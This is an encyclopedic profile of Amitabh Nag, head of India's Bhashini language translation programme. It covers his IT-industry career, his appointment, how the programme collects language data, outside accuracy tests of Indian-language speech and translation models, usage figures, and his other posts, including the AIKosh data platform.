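# Amitabh Nag: Career and Public Role of the Head of India's Bhashini Language Programme

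## Education, earlier career and appointment

Amitabh Nag is an Indian technology executive who heads the Digital India Bhashini Division (DIBD), the government body that manages India's National Language Translation Mission (NLTM), known publicly as Bhashini. The mission uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make digital services usable in Indian languages. Nag became chief executive officer (CEO) in March 2023, according to *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI*, a report by the Indian business news site Inc42. Before that he worked mainly for information technology (IT) companies, including Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), HP and Coforge, and much of his work there was for government customers. He was still in the post on 3 December 2026, when he spoke at a technology summit in New Delhi, according to the news agency IANS's report *Data key to take language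 AI to every citizen* (2026).

Most of the public information about his earlier life comes from short profiles published by conferences, boards and trade magazines. These list the same main employers but give few dates or job titles and almost no information about his education.

### The ministry, the corporation and the division

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) funds and supervises the mission through Digital India Corporation (DIC), a not-for-profit company it set up to carry out its digital programmes. The company was called Media Lab Asia until September 2017, according to a jobs site's listing, MySarkariNaukri's *Digital India Corporation Invites Application for Chief Executive Officer Recruitment 2022* (2022). DIBD is an "independent business division" inside DIC. Its job is to manage and execute the mission and to bring the work of government, industry,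 universities and startups into one open repository, according to Digital India Corporation's *Web Advertisement* (2023).

Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Bhashini on 4 July 2022, at the opening of Digital India Week in Gandhinagar, Gujarat. According to the government's Digital India website, its aim is to provide easy access to the internet and digital services in Indian languages, including by voice, and to help people create content in those languages.

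Nag therefore has superiors in both the company and the ministry. In October 2023 Akash Tripathi, a senior MeitY official, was in charge of the division and the ministry's other AI work, according to *Akash Tripathi assumes additional charge as CEO of India Semiconductor Mission*. DIC also has its own chief executive. In January 2025 a cabinet committee gave that job to Nand Kumarum, a career civil servant, for six months, according to Indian Masterminds' *IAS Nand Kumarum Assigned Addl Charge as CEO of MyGov*. By contrast, DIC had publicly advertised the job of DIBD head and accepted applicants from business.

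### Company career

The longest list of Nag's employers is in Digital Terminal's *Amitabh Nag Takes On Additional Role As Director Of IndiaAI*, a trade-press report from March 2025. He started as an executive at Iris Software and also worked for Hinditron Informatics, NIIT Technologies, NextBrick Solutions, HP, Coforge and East India Udyog. He spent more than 14 years at TCS, one of India's largest IT services companies, in roles that included strategy, marketing, project management, dealings with policymakers and financial oversight. The report gives no dates for these jobs and no source for the biography.

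The list may also count one employer twice. NIIT Technologies changed its name to Coforge on 3 August 2020 (Coforge, 2024). Nag may have worked there in two separate periods, or Digital Terminal may have listed one job under both names.

Coforge is the only employer for which a source gives both Nag's title and an approximate date. In 2021 a trade magazine profile, CIOTechOutlook's *Coforge*, quoted him as Senior Vice President and Head of India Business. The article is close to an advertisement, and Nag promotes the company in it. He described a project to automate and connect the finance, operations, inventory and personnel records of a large, unnamed Indian security organisation so that its managers could make decisions faster. He also said Coforge had been among the first to keep government projects going through the lockdown, because its staff could deliver and support the systems from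 anywhere. The magazine, not Nag, listed multilingual systems among the things that could help Indian users, which is the only hint of language technology in public information about his years in industry.

Nag's job title and dates at HP are unknown. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amitabh Nag* describes his posts at TCS, HP and Coforge together as "senior roles" in which he managed digital projects for governments and businesses. When he left Coforge and whether he went straight to Bhashini are also unclear, which leaves his employment between the 2021 profile and March 2023 unaccounted for.

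*Shri Amitabh Nag*, an official profile from the National Credit Guarantee Trustee Company (NCGTC), on whose board he sits, lists his specialities as business management, sales and marketing, and the execution of IT projects, and says he led business units. It mentions no research in linguistics or machine learning. Nag described how he managed people in those years in an interview with Entrepreneur India: "Perhaps I was a bit authoritarian earlier" (Gupta, 2024, *'AI For All' Capability Builder*). He said he now collects other people's views before he decides.

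### Passport Seva and the company-filing system

In the introduction to a 2024 interview with Nag, the online magazine The Interview World credited him with "overseeing the successful delivery" of large government projects "like Passport Seva and MCA". It did not give his position on either project, the years he worked on them or the part he oversaw. The introduction is also full of praise, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond some senior involvement.

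Passport Seva ("passport service") is the system through which Indians apply for passports. The Ministry of External Affairs, which issues them, had too few offices and outdated systems to serve a growing middle class that wanted to travel. The programme began in 2008, according to Business Today's *MEA selects TCS for second phase of Passport Seva Program* (2022). It was a public-private partnership in which the ministry kept the legal power to grant passports, while TCS supplied the technology and ran the surrounding operations. At the outset, Elets eGov, a magazine about digital government, reported a conservative cost estimate of more than 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion rupees) and a plan to start pilots within seven months. Under the build-own-operate-transfer contract, TCS was to build the system at its own expense, run it for a set period and then hand it over.

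TCS had to deliver much more than software. According to its own account, *The World in Your Hands*, the system went live in 2010 with a redesigned workflow, an application system and an online portal. TCS also set up 77 passport centres and staffed them with more than 2,500 people. It ran the data centres, the disaster recovery and a call centre that worked in 17 regional languages. TCS says the system now handles more than 130,000 people a day and that an ordinary passport takes six to eight days, not counting the police check. These are the supplier's own figures, but they give an idea of the scale.

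A project of that size had many managers, and Nag did not lead TCS's government unit for its whole history. Friends of Us' *Tanmoy Chakrabarty* names Chakrabarty as the unit's vice president and global head during his 14 years at the company. Nag probably worked on the first phase of the passport project, since he was at Coforge by 2021 and the ministry did not choose TCS for the second phase, which includes electronic passports, until January 2022. Asked in 2024 whether India could lead the world in AI, he cited passport issuance, digital payments, tax filing and the distribution of Covid vaccines as evidence that the country can use technology at scale, according to Business Today's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag highlights AI platform's role in bridging language gaps* (2024).

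"MCA" almost certainly means the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which keeps the register of Indian companies. Its electronic system, MCA21, was meant to replace paper filing. Companies use it to register and to submit legally required accounts and returns with digital signatures, and the public can use it to inspect company records. TCS built the first version and ran it from 2006, which fits with Nag's years at the company. The only evidence for his part in the project is the mention of "MCA" in The Interview World, which does not show whether he sold the project, managed part of it or supervised the people who did.

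### Work for two ministries

Inc42 reported that Nag had worked with MeitY and the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare before he took over Bhashini. Digital Terminal describes him as "Chairman" at MeitY and a member of an advisory board on AI at the agriculture ministry, which suggests more limited roles than government employment.

Nag cannot have been chairman of MeitY itself, because a minister heads the ministry and it has no chairman. He more likely chaired a committee or working group under it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes him, in the present tense, as chairing a working group that is building India's first large-scale datasets for AI research, and mentions this alongside his Bhashini post. If Digital Terminal refers to the same chairmanship, Inc42 probably placed it too early.

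It is also unclear when Nag held the advisory seat at the agriculture ministry, since neither Inc42 nor Digital Terminal gave a date. It could have been during his Coforge years, when advising a possible customer would have been normal for a head of Indian business. It could equally have been after March 2023, since the ministry runs a voice chatbot for farmers that he presented in 2024 as a leading use of Bhashini. The safest reading is that he held two part-time advisory roles, perhaps before Bhashini and perhaps during it. No source shows that either ministry employed him before 2023.

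### The post as advertised in 2022

DIC advertised for a chief executive of DIBD at the end of September 2022, less than three months after the launch of Bhashini, and took applications until 16 October. The more detailed of two reports on the notice is by Chandra (2022), in *Digital India Corporation Recruitment 2022*. There was one vacancy, in New Delhi. The terms were:

| Item | Terms that Chandra reported |
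|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree in engineering or technology, and an MBA or equivalent |
| Exception | DIC could relax the education requirement for candidates with strong experience |
| Experience | 10 years of planning and managing technology projects in senior executive roles |
| Age | 35 to 62 on 16 October 2022 |
| Pay | Up to 3 lakh (300,000) rupees a month |
| Term | Fixed, to February 2025 |
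| Extension | Up to one year at a time, and no more than two years in total |

DIC also wanted someone who had led large-scale technology work, could build networks of partners, and had experience buying technology for an organisation, including through "challenge mode", in which firms compete to solve a problem set by the buyer. Chandra's summary of the requirements does not mention knowledge of languages or AI. The description suits Nag, who had spent years on the supplier's side of government contracts. DIC planned to shortlist and interview candidates, and the final choice had to satisfy the Government of India.

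The two reports of the notice give the same age range, pay and closing date but differ on the experience required, which is 15 to 20 years in MySarkariNaukri and ten in Chandra. Chandra also gives two dates for the end of the term, first February 2025 and a few lines later February 2022. The second must be a slip, because it falls seven months before the notice came out. An official document supports the first date. In February 2023 DIC advertised nine more jobs in the same division, for product managers, support managers and publicity staff, with terms to March 2025. Its reference number contains "CEO/10/2022", which suggests that DIC was using the file it had opened to recruit the chief executive.

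A first term ending in February 2025 could be extended by at most two years, to February 2027, and DIC could add no more than one year at a time. Nag was still CEO in December 2026, about 21 months after the first term would have ended. If the advertised terms applied to him, DIC must have extended his appointment twice, and he would have to leave within about three months unless DIC changed the rules or made a new appointment.

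It is not known whether the advertised terms applied to Nag. Inc42, NCGTC and IANS all name him as CEO, and none of them gives the terms of his contract or explains how DIC selected him. It is a fair guess that he was hired through this advertisement, since it was for the same post and closed five months before he started. But DIC could have negotiated different pay or a different term with him, and the ministry could have changed the conditions later. The 3 lakh rupees a month is the advertised maximum, and no source reports what he earns.

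Nag joined a division that was still hiring. In February 2023, only weeks before he arrived, DIC advertised nine jobs there, including roles managing the division's products and bringing government departments onto the platform.

### Education and length of experience

Digital Terminal is the only source that lists any qualifications for Nag, a diploma in information systems and IT and a bachelor's degree in computer engineering. It gives no institution or year for either. The same article contains the muddled line about a chairman at MeitY, so it is not enough on its own to confirm the qualifications. Both are plausible for someone with his career, and nothing contradicts them.

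The more official biographies don't mention a degree. NCGTC's biography and Cypher's *Amitabh Nag*, a speaker profile for a 2026 AI conference, cover his employers, skills and awards in nearly the same words. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East doesn't mention a degree either.

Nag's appointment does not prove that he has either the engineering degree or the MBA listed in the job advertisement, because DIC said that it could relax the education requirement for candidates with strong experience, and Nag had a great deal of experience. If Digital Terminal's list is accurate and complete, he has the engineering degree but no MBA, and DIC would have had to accept his diploma as an equivalent or use the exception.

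The length of Nag's career is also uncertain. NCGTC and Cypher both give him "over 30 years" of experience, and Digital Terminal has "over three decades", but Inc42 wrote "about 43 years" in March 2025. These figures do not strictly conflict, but few people with 43 years of experience would describe it as "over 30". Inc42's figure would mean that he began work in about 1982. A candidate at the advertised age limit of 62 in October 2022 would have been about 22 then, so the figure is possible if Nag was close to the limit and started work straight after college. Alternatively, Inc42 may have added together the lengths of jobs and board seats that he held at the same time, counting some years more than once. The figure cannot be checked without a birth date or a dated first job, so "over 30 years" is safer.

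## Running the National Language Translation Mission

Nag took over a programme that others had designed. In September 2018 the head of the prime minister's science advisory council asked Rajeev Sangal, a computer scientist who specialised in Indian languages, to plan a translation programme. Sangal, who became the founding chair of the mission's executive committee, decided to cover speech as well as text, in all 22 official Indian languages and English. The plan made the data and models free to download and let people correct the machine's output, as Sangal recalls in *Genesis of Bhashini*. The research went to 13 consortia, with more than 70 groups at over 30 institutions.

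That left Nag to turn the research into working services, find organisations to use them and keep the supply of data growing. Gupta calls Nag's decision to take the research to the market a turning point in his leadership.

### The five layers

In *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*, an interview with the Swiss science network Swissnex, Nag describes the system as five layers, each built on the one below.

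| Layer | What it holds | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings, transcripts and matching sentences for each language | Research institutes, field workers, volunteers and states |
| Models | AI models for speech, translation and reading printed text | Research institutes |
| Platform | Connections through which other software can use the models | DIBD |
| Applications | Chatbots, website translation and other services | Startups, companies and government bodies, including DIBD |
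| Adaptation | Changes to suit each organisation's vocabulary and users | The organisations themselves, with DIBD |

A spoken request passes through three models in turn. Speech recognition turns sound into text, machine translation puts the text into another language, and speech synthesis converts the translation to speech. Mistakes carry forward, so if speech recognition gets the name of a crop wrong, the translation will name the wrong crop too.

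According to Nag, the layers let the programme add a language by plugging in a dataset and a model, without rebuilding everything above them. The difficulty is finding the data. A model needs a large body of text or speech to learn from, and for many Indian languages no such body existed in digital form.

### Collecting data

For these low-resource languages, field workers showed people pictures, recorded them talking about what they saw, and had the speech translated to build a first model, Nag told the December 2026 summit that IANS reported. Pictures suit languages with little text to read aloud, and they draw out something closer to ordinary speech. For Bodo and Sindhi, the programme also looked for people who knew both the language and English and could write matching sentences. About 200 translators were working in the field in early 2024, according to Analytics India Magazine's *[Exclusive]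 Bhashini's Amitabh Nag on Breaking Language Barriers in India*.

This is slow and expensive, and Nag has called it "brute force". The cheaper method is Bhashadaan ("language donation"), through which the public can speak, write or listen to samples online. Nag said in early 2024 that it was "not meeting our initial expectations" and that he planned a campaign to build it up. By December 2026 he reported a fair degree of success with voluntary campaigns. The government told parliament in March 2026 that more than 10,000 people had joined Bhashini Samudaye, the programme's contributor community, according to Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*. That number does not show how much each person contributed, or in which language. An August 2026 agreement with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, encourages its officials and the public to contribute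 text, audio and video, according to IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026).

State governments now run campaigns of their own, some paid and some unpaid. In Goa the chief minister launched one for Konkani. The need there is easy to show with word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition. It compares the machine's transcript with a correct one:

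WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) reports a rate of 53.5% in Konkani and 13.8% in Hindi for IndicConformer, an open speech model from the research lab AI4Bharat. IndicConformer was still the best of the four systems tested in Konkani. The test used only 11 minutes of Konkani audio, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real weakness.

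Paying people for recordings helps reach those who can't afford to volunteer, but it also rewards quantity, so someone has to check the recordings. Unpaid campaigns probably attract people who are already most comfortable with technology. Both approaches raise questions about consent and ownership. CommBox's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* lists the lack of common data standards and unresolved privacy and intellectual property issues among the problems facing Indian voice technology.

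Most of the data came from outside Nag's division. AI4Bharat, a lab at the engineering university IIT Madras, supplies 80% of it, according to a TIME profile quoted by Connected to India. It is unclear whether that means 80% of the recorded hours, sentences or files. Business Today's *IIT Madras professor Mitesh Khapra joins Elon Musk, Sam Altman* (2025) gives the share only as "most". Khapra, who heads the lab, also leads the mission's Data Management Unit, according to AI4Bharat. The lab's researchers held a pilot workshop for Assamese speakers in December 2022, three months before Nag arrived, and later recorded people in almost 500 of India's roughly 700 districts.

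The ministry's Bhashini programme helped to pay for IndicVoices, AI4Bharat's speech dataset in 22 languages, according to Inc42's *AI4Bharat Collecting 10 Tn Tokens To Build Next Generation Of AI Services*. So when Nag says "we went into the field", he is speaking for a national programme in which a university lab did much of the fieldwork. The lab also works with other partners, and in September 2026 it released open models for Indian languages with the chipmaker NVIDIA and Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026).

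The designers knew that foreign technology companies could also use the open data, and accepted this drawback. Sangal had reservations but concluded that restrictions would hurt Indian researchers and startups more. Khapra welcomes foreign use, arguing that Indian speakers benefit whoever builds the better model.

### Releasing early

Nag's most distinctive choice has been to release services before they work well. He told Swissnex that if the programme waited to perfect a product for 1.4 billion people, it would never reach them. Instead, the programme starts with a narrow use, shows that the service is useful, collects feedback and improves the models. He says this saves a great deal on data collection, because people whose languages are poorly supported or missing have a reason to help.

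*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for part of this. It tested speech models on unscripted telephone conversations. Systems with strong scores on a popular public test often did much worse on these calls, so a developer who stays in the laboratory can easily believe that a model is ready when it isn't.

The method depends on users noticing and reporting mistakes. Someone reading a clumsy translation of a website can usually see that something is wrong, but a farmer speaking to a chatbot in one language may not know what it passed on in another. Sangal's design lets people correct recordings but not live conversations, which many of the newer services handle.

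Maharashtra's farming app MahaVISTAAR-AI, which uses Bhashini, gives advice on pest management. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) warns that a wrong pesticide name or dose can destroy a crop or harm someone's health. The study examined 10,934 recordings from Farmer.Chat, an advice service run by the researchers' organisation, Digital Green. One system heard *gehun* (wheat) as *gaon* (village). Across all the systems, 34% of errors fell on important farming terms such as crops, pests, soil and weather.

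Health is a newer market for the programme. DIBD demonstrated health care applications at a summit in New Delhi on 20 November 2026, according to Odisha Diary's *BHASHINI Showcases Multilingual AI Applications for Healthcare at Global Digital Health Summit* (2026). *ASHABot* (2024) describes problems in a trial of a different system, a chatbot for India's community health workers, who are known as ASHAs. Test users asked 374 questions, and the chatbot answered 75 of them with "I don't know", mainly because of translation or transcription errors. In one case it had translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's ordinary meaning in Hindi. This failure was fairly safe because the worker got no answer instead of a wrong one, but nine other answers were inaccurate.

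Forms are riskier, because a wrong entry can go unnoticed until an official rejects the application. *FormBharo* (2026), which tested a voice assistant for filling in forms in rural India, warns that incorrect data could delay or prevent access to care. It calls for more rigorous testing before wide use, and for ways to confirm or correct what the system records.

Nag's argument therefore works best for services such as website translation, where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. For welfare and health, it holds only if the service reads its interpretation back to the user and can transfer them to a person. Without these safeguards, early errors harm the people least able to correct them.

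### The voice payment example

Nag cites a voice payment app as an example of a model improving through use. The general-purpose model did worse in the app's early trials than elsewhere because payments have their own vocabulary. The team collected speech from that setting and retrained the model several times, which raised accuracy to "95% to 100%", he told The Interview World in 2024, and the service then went live. AI4Bharat says its speech recognition supports voice payments for NPCI, which runs India's retail payment systems. That may be the same service, in which case the lab probably did much of the retraining.

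The lesson about vocabulary is sound, but the figure is hard to interpret. The interviewer had asked about the accuracy of translation, while a voice payment depends mainly on recognising speech. Nag also did not say whether he was counting words, whole commands or completed payments. If a model gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it will get an eight-word command entirely right about 66% of the time (0.95^8), so about one command in three would contain a mistake. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but an error in the amount or the recipient's name would not be.

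He also gave no starting figure, number of trials or list of languages. The result depends on whether the test used new speakers, since a model can score very well on voices and phrases from its training data. Even if the 95% figure is right, it would be good for a search box but poor for sending money, unless the app asked the user to confirm each payment.

### Winning users

The farmers' chatbot that Nag presented in 2024, Kisan e-Mitra ("farmer's e-friend"), answers questions about PM Kisan, an income support scheme for farmers. They can ask by voice about eligibility and missing payments. The agriculture ministry runs the scheme, and Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* presents the chatbot's question-answering as Wadhwani AI's own work. Bhashini provides the language support, which has grown from five languages to 11, according to Apolitical's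 *Kisan e-Mitra*.

The official figures for the chatbot's use are hard to reconcile. In spring 2025 the government reported over 20,000 queries a day and more than 9.2 million in all, according to Construction World's *Kisan e-Mitra and IoT-Enabled Systems Boost Agricultural Productivity*. By December 2025 the total was 9.3 million and the daily figure was over 8,000, according to Lokmat Times. The total had therefore risen by about 100,000 in eight months, or a few hundred queries a day, whereas 8,000 a day would have added nearly two million. A 2026 answer in the Parliament of India's digital library again gives over 8,000 a day, with a total above 9.5 million. The daily figure may be an average since the chatbot's launch, in which case recent use is far lower than that figure suggests.

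TelecomTalk's *PM-KISAN Scheme Disburses Rs 4.27 Lakh Crore; AI Chatbot Boosts Farmer Outreach* reports that about 5.3 million farmers had asked those 9.5 million questions, an average of fewer than two each. This could be because most farmers got what they needed the first time or because many gave up, and the published totals don't show which.

The government took a more cautious approach with CAG-BHASHINI Anuvaad, a tool announced on 30 September 2026 that translates documents for the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits public spending. DIBD customised it to keep terminology consistent and to control who can see the documents, according to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026). The auditor general, K. Sanjay Murthy, said citizens should be able to read audit findings in languages they understand. An error in an audit report could put the blame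 on the wrong department or misstate a sum, but the office's staff remain responsible for checking the text. This is close to Sangal's original plan, in which people correct the machine until it is good enough to work alone.

### What the usage figures show

At the December 2026 summit, IANS reported that the programme had over 350 AI models, more than 100 use cases and over 30 reference applications, which are working examples that others can copy. The number of models has barely changed since October 2025, when Sangal gave the same "350+" in an interview with Kanavi (2025), *A Revolution In Indian Languages Is Waiting To Be Unleashed*. The models may have improved since then.

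Bhashini's total number of inferences, or single runs of a model, has risen from 5 billion to over 11 billion, according to a ministry statement of 1 December in IANS's *India's BHASHINI gains global recognition through UNDP Atlas of Innovation listing* (2026). The statement gives no starting date for the rise.

The number of inferences measures how much work the computers do. One spoken exchange can use three, for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, and a single web page may need many. The count includes wrong translations, and it rises when a user has to repeat a question because the system misheard it.

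Nag also claimed growth of about 20% a month in an undated interview, from 2025 or later, with Nijhum Rudra of Elets News Network, but he did not say what was growing. If he meant total inferences, they would rise from 5 billion to 11 billion in a little over four months.

It took about twice as long. *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*, an announcement carried by the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) on 12 March, reports over 6 billion inferences, at 15 million a day. At that pace, the total would have passed 5 billion in early January. However, a February document from the government's Press Information Bureau still put it at over 4 billion. That figure was probably out of date, since adding 2 billion at 15 million a day takes more than four months. Allowing for both figures, the rise from 5 billion to 11 billion took between nine and 11 months,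 or 7 to 9% growth a month.

From 12 March to 1 December, the programme added about 5 billion inferences, an average of 19 million a day. If daily use had started at 15 million and grown by 20% a month, the total would have passed 15 billion by December.

Nag's claim may have been true earlier. In early 2024 he said the platform received about 100,000 requests a day. If a request is roughly the same as an inference, reaching 15 million a day in about two years required average growth of just over 20% a month. Growth usually slows as a service gets larger, so Nag was probably describing a fast early period that had ended by 2026.

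### Tests of accuracy

Nag told Rudra that Bhashini's translations were well above current market standards, and Sangal says the technology is at least as good as that of the multinational companies. Results from outside tests are more mixed. The five published comparisons described here include models from the mission's research network but not the service that Bhashini itself hosts, which may run other models or customised versions. *Vimarsha* (2026), for example, tested ten speech systems, including IndicConformer, on about 100 hours of audio in all 22 official languages.

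Bhogale and colleagues provide the largest set of results, from 536 hours of telephone conversation. These are some of the word error rates, in per cent:

| Language | IndicConformer | Sarvam Audio (Indian, commercial) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Bengali | 10.7 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Maithili | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 31.6 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 35.4 | 20.9 | 18.4 |

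The researchers treat an error rate of 20% as a rough limit for practical use. IndicConformer's error rate is comfortably below that in Hindi but far above it in Bhojpuri, a language spoken in some of the poorer parts of northern India. Error rates were even higher for migrants, with Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu facing rates of 55 to 65%.

This test is not independent of the mission's suppliers, because Khapra helped write it. The team also used IndicConformer to draft the reference transcripts in four languages, including Maithili, the only language in the table where it ranks first. Native speakers checked those drafts repeatedly, but IndicConformer may still have had some advantage.

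Chandrashekar and colleagues had no such connection, and their results are much worse for AI4Bharat. On Hindi recordings from farmers and farm advisers in Bihar, its model had an error rate of 59.8%, the highest of ten systems, compared with 16.2% for Google's. In Odia its error rate was 64.8%, slightly lower than Google's 70.7%, but the best system's was 35.1%. They tested an AI4Bharat model called IndicASR, so the result may not apply to IndicConformer. Dialect and background talk probably account for some of the errors, but a farmers' service has to work in those conditions.

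*BaatCheet* (2026) compared nine translation systems on everyday dialogue using COMET, an automatic score for how well a translation matches its source and a human translation, where higher is better. Across five language pairs among English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, Google averaged 0.848, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini 0.837, and IndicTrans2, the open model that Bhashini released in 2023, 0.804. The gap is modest, and Sangal had warned from the start that conversation is harder to translate than lectures, but the result does not support a claim that Bhashini outperforms commercial systems.

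*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), which the ministry funded through the mission, used human ratings to build a translation quality score for Indian languages. DIBD could apply a score like this to its live services and publish the results alongside the inference count.

### Cost and uptake

When Rudra asked how much the government had invested in the division, Nag gave the growth rate but no investment figure, and referred the question to the ministry. His account is therefore not enough to judge whether the programme is good value. He acknowledged that making it sustainable as a business was a significant challenge.

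In March 2023 Sulata Deo, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the mission had met the goals of its action plan and, if not, why (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Status of BHASHINI*, 2023). Nag became CEO that same month, so any shortcomings at that point predated his tenure.

The most informed criticism comes from Sangal, who supports the programme. He told Kanavi in October 2025 that the technology had made major progress and that the central government had begun to use it, but that two other parts of the plan were "much delayed": a market in which startups sell language services to publishers and other companies, and a popular movement of schools, colleges and state governments creating material in Indian languages. Both fall largely within Nag's job of winning users, and he had been in the post for two and a half years by then. In 2024 Nag spoke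 of working with six or seven startups. Sangal also blames government accounting software, which can't easily handle projects that several institutions share and was outside Nag's control.

Direct public use is small for a country of India's size. The app had 1.2 million downloads by February 2026, more than three years after its launch, and the platform had over 450 active customers, according to PIB. Most users probably reach Bhashini without knowing it, through a chatbot with another name or one of the more than 500 government websites that run on it. The state data campaigns suggest that Nag has since made some progress on the second of Sangal's complaints.

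## Other offices, public appearances and stated views

Besides heading Bhashini, Nag is a director of DIC, the company his division belongs to, and of NCGTC. NCGTC is a state-owned company that manages guarantee funds, which cover part of a lender's loss when a borrower defaults. At the IndiaAI Mission, the government's wider AI programme, he took charge of the AIKosh data platform and of application development. In 2025 he was a member of a working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), through which governments and experts cooperate on AI policy.

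| Post | Start | What it involves | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director, NCGTC | 11 October 2024 | Overseeing the company as a board member, without managing it | NCGTC's website, undated |
| Director of AIKosh | March 2025 | Heading the national platform for datasets and AI models | Cypher, 2026 |
| Director of application development, IndiaAI Mission | March 2025 | Heading the mission's work on uses of AI | Cypher, 2026 |
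| Director, DIC | Unknown | Overseeing projects that bring technology into public services | Cypher, 2026 |
| Member, GPAI working group | Unknown | Unknown | Inc42, March 2025 |

Inc42 based its report of the two IndiaAI posts on Nag's LinkedIn announcement. He called them an "additional charge", the Indian government's term for a second post held alongside the main one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is the source for the description of the DIC job, and "director" could mean either a member of the company's board or a senior staff title. GPAI had several working groups, and Inc42 did not name his.

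It is hard to confirm that he still holds all of these posts. NCGTC lists him on its website. Cypher's 2026 speaker profile gives the DIC and IndiaAI posts in the present tense, but the organisers may have reused text from 2025, when he also spoke at the conference. Abhishek Singh was chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission in February 2026, and Saurabh Vijay held the job by August, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026). The new chief could have reassigned Nag's duties, though there are no reports of this. No source after March 2025 mentions the GPAI seat.

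Most of his honours come from business media and event organisers. Forbes India and the investment firm Accel named him among the "Top 30 Indian Minds in AI", and MIT Sloan Management Review India put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in technology and innovation, according to Cypher. AIM 100 listed him among the most influential global leaders in AI. He received the Digital Trailblazer Award from Express Computer and the Leadership Award for Digital Inclusion from iLouge Media. The 2024 Global Spin Innovation Summit named him Impact Leader of the Year.

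### AIKosh

AIKosh is a shared library for people who build AI systems. It holds datasets and models from government and other sources, in fields such as health, agriculture and education, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026). Researchers, students, startups and government agencies can search it, although some items need permission. The site also scores datasets, offers tutorials and provides a "sandbox", a workspace for writing and testing code.

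The figures below are from IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*, by a Delhi think tank, except those for February 2026, which are from PIB.

| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 (launch) | 300+ | 80+ | – | – |
| 30 December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

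In 17 months the number of datasets grew about 46-fold and the number of models about fourfold. IMPRI calls this growth "incredibly impressive", but use has grown more slowly than the collection. Downloads per dataset or model on the site fell from about 4.5 in December 2025 to 3.9 by August 2026. The average registered user had downloaded about two items. The number of datasets also doesn't reflect their size, since a small table counts the same as a thousand hours of speech.

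AIKosh opened shortly before Nag took charge of it. Its growth depends heavily on the organisations that supply the data. None of the sources separates his contribution from theirs or names any application he has developed in his other IndiaAI post.

### Public work in 2026

Nag's busiest public period of the year was February, when New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit. There he led the launch of VoicERA, an open-source system for building spoken services. VoicERA combines speech and translation models to handle conversations over the telephone network, so a government department can set up a line for complaints or farming advice. The department can replace individual parts and run the system in the cloud or on its own servers. In principle, the department could use a different speech model for each language, which would help because no single model performed best in every language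 that Bhogale and colleagues tested.

DIBD launched VoicERA with the EkStep Foundation, a nonprofit, in collaboration with the technology organisation COSS, the university IIIT Bengaluru and AI4Bharat, according to Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The ministry's announcement does not specify how much each organisation contributed.

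On 20 February Nag helped present a handheld device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Engineers from Bhashini and Current AI, a public-private partnership that funds and builds public-interest AI, made the prototype in about six weeks, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). It is mainly intended for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks about their surroundings, and the device takes a picture, translates the question into English and speaks the answer in the user's language. In the demonstration it named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. A Bhashini manager said that compressing the models to fit the device had not reduced their accuracy, but gave no test results.

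Nag valued the device mainly because people could carry it to places without a connection. He also wanted to cover more languages and improve the vocabulary of those already covered, partly by digitising about 1.6 million Indian place names. He gave a personal reason for his interest in language. His native Bengali uses one verb for both eating and drinking, and he recalled how people laugh at a child who translates it word for word at school.

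In June DIBD signed an agreement with Kathmandu University's centre for digital public infrastructure and AI. The two will develop Nepali text and speech datasets, translation and speech models, and conversational AI. They will also digitise the literary heritage of smaller languages on both sides of the border. The foreign ministers of India and Nepal attended the exchange of documents, according to IANS's *BHASHINI's open DPI can transform digital access for millions across South Asia* (2026). Nepali is also one of India's 22 official languages, so good data would serve speakers in both countries. IANS reported no budget, deadline or target for the amount of data.

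Nag spoke about communication between doctors and patients at the Global Digital Health Summit in November. He said that multilingual AI could also simplify clinical records and make medical information easier to obtain, according to IANS's *Multilingual AI can improve access to medical information* (2026). He promoted "Data Daan for Health" ("data donation"), which collects the everyday phrases people use for symptoms and matches them with medical terms. This addresses a real weakness, since a literal translation of a local expression can hide the symptom. The official statement on which IANS based its report quotes almost none of his exact words and does not mention the danger of a mistranslated symptom.

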